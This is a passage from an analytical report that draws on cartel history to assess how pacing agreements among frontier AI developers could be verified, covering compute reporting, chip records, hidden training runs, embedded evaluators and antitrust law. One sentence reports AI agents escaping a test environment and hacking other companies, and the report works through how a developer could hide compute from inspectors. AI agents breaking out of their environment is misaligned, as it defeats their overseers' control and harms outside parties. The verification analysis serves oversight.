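Registers of legal cartels avoid some of these problems because they include agreements that no investigator had to uncover. Many countries allowed cartels for most of the second half of the twentieth century. As Andres and colleagues note, Ari Hyytinen, Frode Steen and Otto Toivanen have used such records to study how legal cartels operated in Finland. A registered contract shows what members promised, but not necessarily what they did. The steel agreement of 1926, for example, set a fine of $4 a ton but does not show the later reductions. Members of a legal cartel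 could also write down quotas and send one another invoices without fearing prosecution, so their contracts may include checks and payments that an illegal cartel would consider too dangerous. And because members chose terms to suit their market, a link between a reporting clause and a longer-lived cartel would be as hard to interpret in Finland as in the European Commission's cases.

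## Reported compute and outside verification among AI developers

None of the cartel studies discusses artificial intelligence. But the companies that train the most advanced AI models now talk about slowing down together, and none can see what its rivals are training. If they agreed on a limit, each would have to decide whether to believe the others' reports.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote through its policy institute that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). An open letter asked for a six-month pause in 2023, but no company paused. Felstead thinks none could be confident that the others would follow. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the incentive as economists do for cartels, with each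 developer gaining by continuing while the others stop.

Critics have called the idea a cartel, but researchers who study how to verify AI agreements compare it with nuclear and meat inspection. This report's parallels with the sugar, lysine and other cartels are therefore its own inferences from the cartel record.

### What developers already have to report

Compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest thing to report. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission and keep a record of the training compute, which the Commission can demand to see. California's frontier AI law of 2025 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York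 require developers to publish a safety framework and "system cards", which describe a model's capabilities and risks.

These laws use compute to identify the models that need attention. They don't cap compute or give developers each other's figures. Developers have been reluctant to publish their figures. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the training compute and cited competition as one reason.

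### The pacing proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives and wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an OpenAI statement backing work on such tools. A week before the employees' statement, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

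That September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first step is to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and look at how it trains its models. He calls this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. The second step is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with governments such as China's.

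In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the most advanced models. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

Critics had already accused the companies in September of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of its own regulators. An opinion column in The Patriot Post, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), told the companies to stop "pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". The version in The Alpena News adds that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years. From the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejected Trump's view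 that AI needs no regulation but also didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The sugar refiners' draft code of 1933 combined compulsory reports and audits with a joint veto for the two largest firms. Rules with strict verification can therefore still be captured, which suggests that one way to test the charge of capture in AI is to check who could write and amend the rules.

### Chip records and power use

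Japan's export statistics showed that Takeda had sold more vitamin B2 than it reported. The nearest equivalent for compute is a record of who owns AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres also need many other specialised components, and that the firms that sell them could help reveal a hidden site.

Export figures in the sorbate cartel showed that some Japanese producer was lying, but not which one. Chip records would be more specific because a chip maker knows its customers by name. But a customer can resell its chips or rent them out, so somebody would have to track the chips after the sale.

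*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues for monitoring chips instead of data centres. Most of the hundreds or thousands of medium and large data centres have no AI chips, and some run classified government networks. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data centre electricity went to computing other than AI. On that estimate, a hidden cluster that used 5 percent of all AI electricity would account for less than 1 percent of data centre electricity. Nobody noticed Cheil's unreported lysine in the European market, where it made up about as small a share.

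Power readings are more informative at a single site that a developer has declared, but even there they show only that chips are busy, not what they are doing. The sugar refiners could check a rival's output from its purchases of raw sugar because raw sugar is used only to make refined sugar. AI chips are harder to interpret this way because a developer also needs them to run its finished models for customers.

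Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Running all year, the chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. If the developer reports 3 × 10²⁶ operations of training, the chip count proves only that the true figure was no more than about four times that amount. An inspector would still have to confirm that the remaining chips were serving customers. Network measurements might help, because chips that train one large model together exchange far more data than chips answering separate requests.

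A developer could also lie about what a declared cluster is for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a major AI company claiming to spend $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. The claim would be suspicious whatever the meters showed, because the company's business is AI.

### Proving that there was no hidden run

A developer, like a cartel member, can prove what it did more easily than what it didn't do. It can share genuine logs of every training run it has declared, but those logs don't rule out an undeclared run elsewhere.

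The table shows how long a hidden part of the 100,000 chips would take to reach the European and Californian thresholds. It assumes that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Chips hidden | Share of the total (percent) | Power (megawatts) | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 | 9.5 months | 7.9 years |
| 5,000 | 5 | 7 | 58 days | 19 months |
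| 20,000 | 20 | 28 | 14 days | 4.8 months |

Inspectors therefore have an advantage if the limit applies only to the very largest runs, because a cheating developer has to hide a lot of hardware or wait a long time. With a low limit, hiding 5 percent of the hardware is enough, and the known deceptions in the lysine cartel were between 4 and 8 percent.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests looking for hidden hardware with a method used by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency compares a nuclear facility with its declared design, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure that it has no hidden rooms or piping. Inspectors could check new data centres for hidden rooms in the same way, but only the ones they know about, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many smaller clusters. The paper concedes that checks focused on AI chips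 would fail if thousands of ordinary consumer devices were enough.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes further and would have countries accept continuous on-site verification of total chip use at declared clusters. The methods include measuring power, heat and network traffic, and using on-chip mechanisms that could disable the chips remotely. According to the treaty's commentary, reasonable assurance would probably require a combination of tamper-proof cameras, such on-chip mechanisms and on-site inspectors. The treaty also plans for research into better methods. A group of companies could hardly impose such verification on one another, though governments could agree to it.

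### Who would refuse to take part

American, the largest sugar refiner, probably refused to share its sales figures because it had the least to learn in return. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic was the first AI developer to offer to admit outside evaluators, even though *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described it as winning the AI race. By American's logic, the leader would have resisted verification most.

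An outside evaluator, unlike a rival, can keep a developer's compute figures confidential. It could report only whether the developer had stayed within the limit. Publishing the developers' combined compute would reveal more, because there are so few leading developers that each could subtract its own figure and learn a good deal about the rest.

The other difference is that a leader may gain from the limit, because it keeps its lead if everyone slows down. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. This doesn't show that Amodei's concern is insincere, and Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. But it does suggest that the firms behind would be more likely to hold out. ADM and Sewon,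 the lysine producers that most wanted to grow, likewise objected to quotas that kept them where they were.

Checking members' reports does nothing about developers outside the agreement. They could be a bigger problem than cheats within it, as Chinese producers probably were for the vitamin C cartel. Anthropic's institute warned that an AI slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up".

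### Evaluators who need permission to enter

Godchaux let the Sugar Institute audit its sugar stocks, then changed its mind. Most outside checks on AI developers have the same weakness, because the developer can withdraw its consent. Six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

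Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. The cartel record supports his objection. Sarrió, which had reason to fear a dominant rival, accepted an inspection, while Godchaux could back out of one without much consequence.

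The draft treaty mentions a stronger arrangement that already applies to American meat producers, who may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present. A developer under such a rule could still send the evaluators away, but it would have to stop training.

The choice of evaluator matters too. The lysine producers quarrelled over whose accountants to admit, and the peroxide producers' consultants depended on the cartel for their fees. According to The Decoder's summary, the legislation that Anthropic proposed in 2026 would require every leading developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from picking the most lenient one, and false statements would carry civil penalties. These rules would address the problem the lysine producers quarrelled over fairly well, provided that the companies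 don't control the ratings.

An evaluator with an employee's access could also notice what an accountant would miss, such as engineers working on a project that appears in no log. Work done elsewhere would be harder to detect. Ajinomoto seems to have planned to hide lysine in its Thai business, and a developer might similarly use an affiliate or a rented cluster abroad.

### What a developer could pay for exceeding its limit

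Citric acid producers that sold more than their quotas compensated the others by buying from them. The closest equivalent for AI developers would be chip time. A developer that exceeded its compute limit could train less in the next period or let the others use some of its chips.

At the speed assumed above, one chip performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Suppose a developer has a limit of 10²⁶ operations and uses 20 percent more. The excess is about 14 million chip-hours, which would cost about $28 million to rent at $2 an hour. If the extra training produced a clearly better model, a firm with billions in revenue would gladly pay that. Emile Mayrisch wanted a low fine in the steel pact of 1926 for this reason.

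Giving up chip time also wouldn't undo the breach, because the developer would still have the model it trained and whatever its researchers learned from it. In the citric acid cartel, by contrast, each ton that Haarmann & Reimer bought from ADM replaced one that it would otherwise have made itself. The other developers might ask for access to the model instead of chip time, but if they had agreed to the limit because such a model was dangerous, sharing it would increase the danger.

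Payments among developers would also leave out the people the limit was meant to protect. Courts can order a company to compensate those it has harmed, and Amodei wants any new law to leave that liability intact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but argues that liability alone isn't enough. Fines seem more promising than payments among developers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or €300 million for a company that takes in €10 billion.

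### Whether competition law would allow an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds, such as price fixing, without considering any justification. Lawfare treats a coordinated pause in AI development as a hard case. ProMarket warns that even a private alliance for sharing safety information could break the law.

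Felstead sees a serious risk that courts would condemn a pause automatically, because it is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. He examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement carries the most risk. An intermediate option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend but notes that one firm's failed test would still stop another firm's work.

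Verification makes the legal problem worse, because the commitments, notices to competitors, checks and penalties that would keep developers to a pause would also prove to a court that they had an agreement. The scorecards that the cartels of the 1990s used to catch cheating created the same problem.

A safety defence might not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that competitive bidding endangered the public. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient with AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing that in court.

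If European courts treated a pause as a cartel, an evaluator that knowingly ran it could also be held liable, as AC-Treuhand was in the peroxide case.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four American consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* on 18 September 2026, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint treats Amodei's September essay as an offer and Sam Altman's reply for OpenAI as acceptance, and it uses no secret documents. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman said two days later that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs present this as evidence that the companies knew the antitrust risk. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The public statements show that the companies wanted to coordinate,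 but they don't prove that the companies agreed on a limit.

The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of firms that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

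Antitrust specialists are less divided than the politicians. Most experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's informal poll, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), opposed an antitrust exemption but thought agency guidance would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells a firm whether it intends to challenge the firm's plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

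Such a letter might offer less protection than it seems to. The sugar refiners showed their plan to the Department of Justice, which raised no objection but prosecuted them less than four years later. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its competitors. He considers this the least likely option in the near term.

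Under antitrust law, reporting compute looks safer than agreeing on a joint limit. In 1936 the Supreme Court let sugar refiners keep pooling statistics if buyers could have them too. Developers that published their training compute figures, or gave them to a regulator, would be doing something closer to what the Court allowed than to setting a quota.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference from a cartel is that governments can compel a developer to report. No court would have enforced a lysine producer's promise to report honestly to Ajinomoto, but a developer that lies to the European Commission risks a large fine, and its staff can report the lie without confessing to a crime of their own. Within one legal system, a bank's reports to its supervisor are therefore a better model than a cartel's scorecards. Cartels are a more useful model for agreements between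 governments, because no court can make the United States or China pay.

Compute is also a poorer measure than tonnage. A ton of lysine is worth the same whoever makes it, but a developer who finds a better method can get a stronger model from the same number of operations. Every developer's compute report could therefore be accurate while one developer's models went well past the capability the others had in mind. For this reason AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by the capability AI systems reach, not the compute used, though capability is harder to audit.

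Cartels could tolerate small amounts of false reporting. Cheil hid 738 tonnes of lysine sales, and the price still held up. Cartels could also wait until December to settle, because a firm that had sold more than its share by June could sell less in the autumn. But if the danger from AI comes from a single model, one hidden training run may be enough to cause harm, and a year-end check would come too late.

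The usual punishment, letting the agreement collapse, works badly for the same reason. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, the threat of collapse keeps firms honest, and a collapse costs them only profit. If a pause in AI development collapsed, the race would resume, and people outside the agreement would bear much of the risk. To avoid that, the other developers might overlook a suspicious report, much as the lysine producers kept fixing prices with Sewon after it stopped reporting.

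The cartels used their reports to overcharge customers, so they had to keep the reports secret. Developers with a lawful agreement could publish their figures and let journalists, customers and former employees look for mistakes. Customers might still lose something. The *Buist* plaintiffs say a slowdown would deprive them of better products, which could be true even if it also made the plaintiffs safer.
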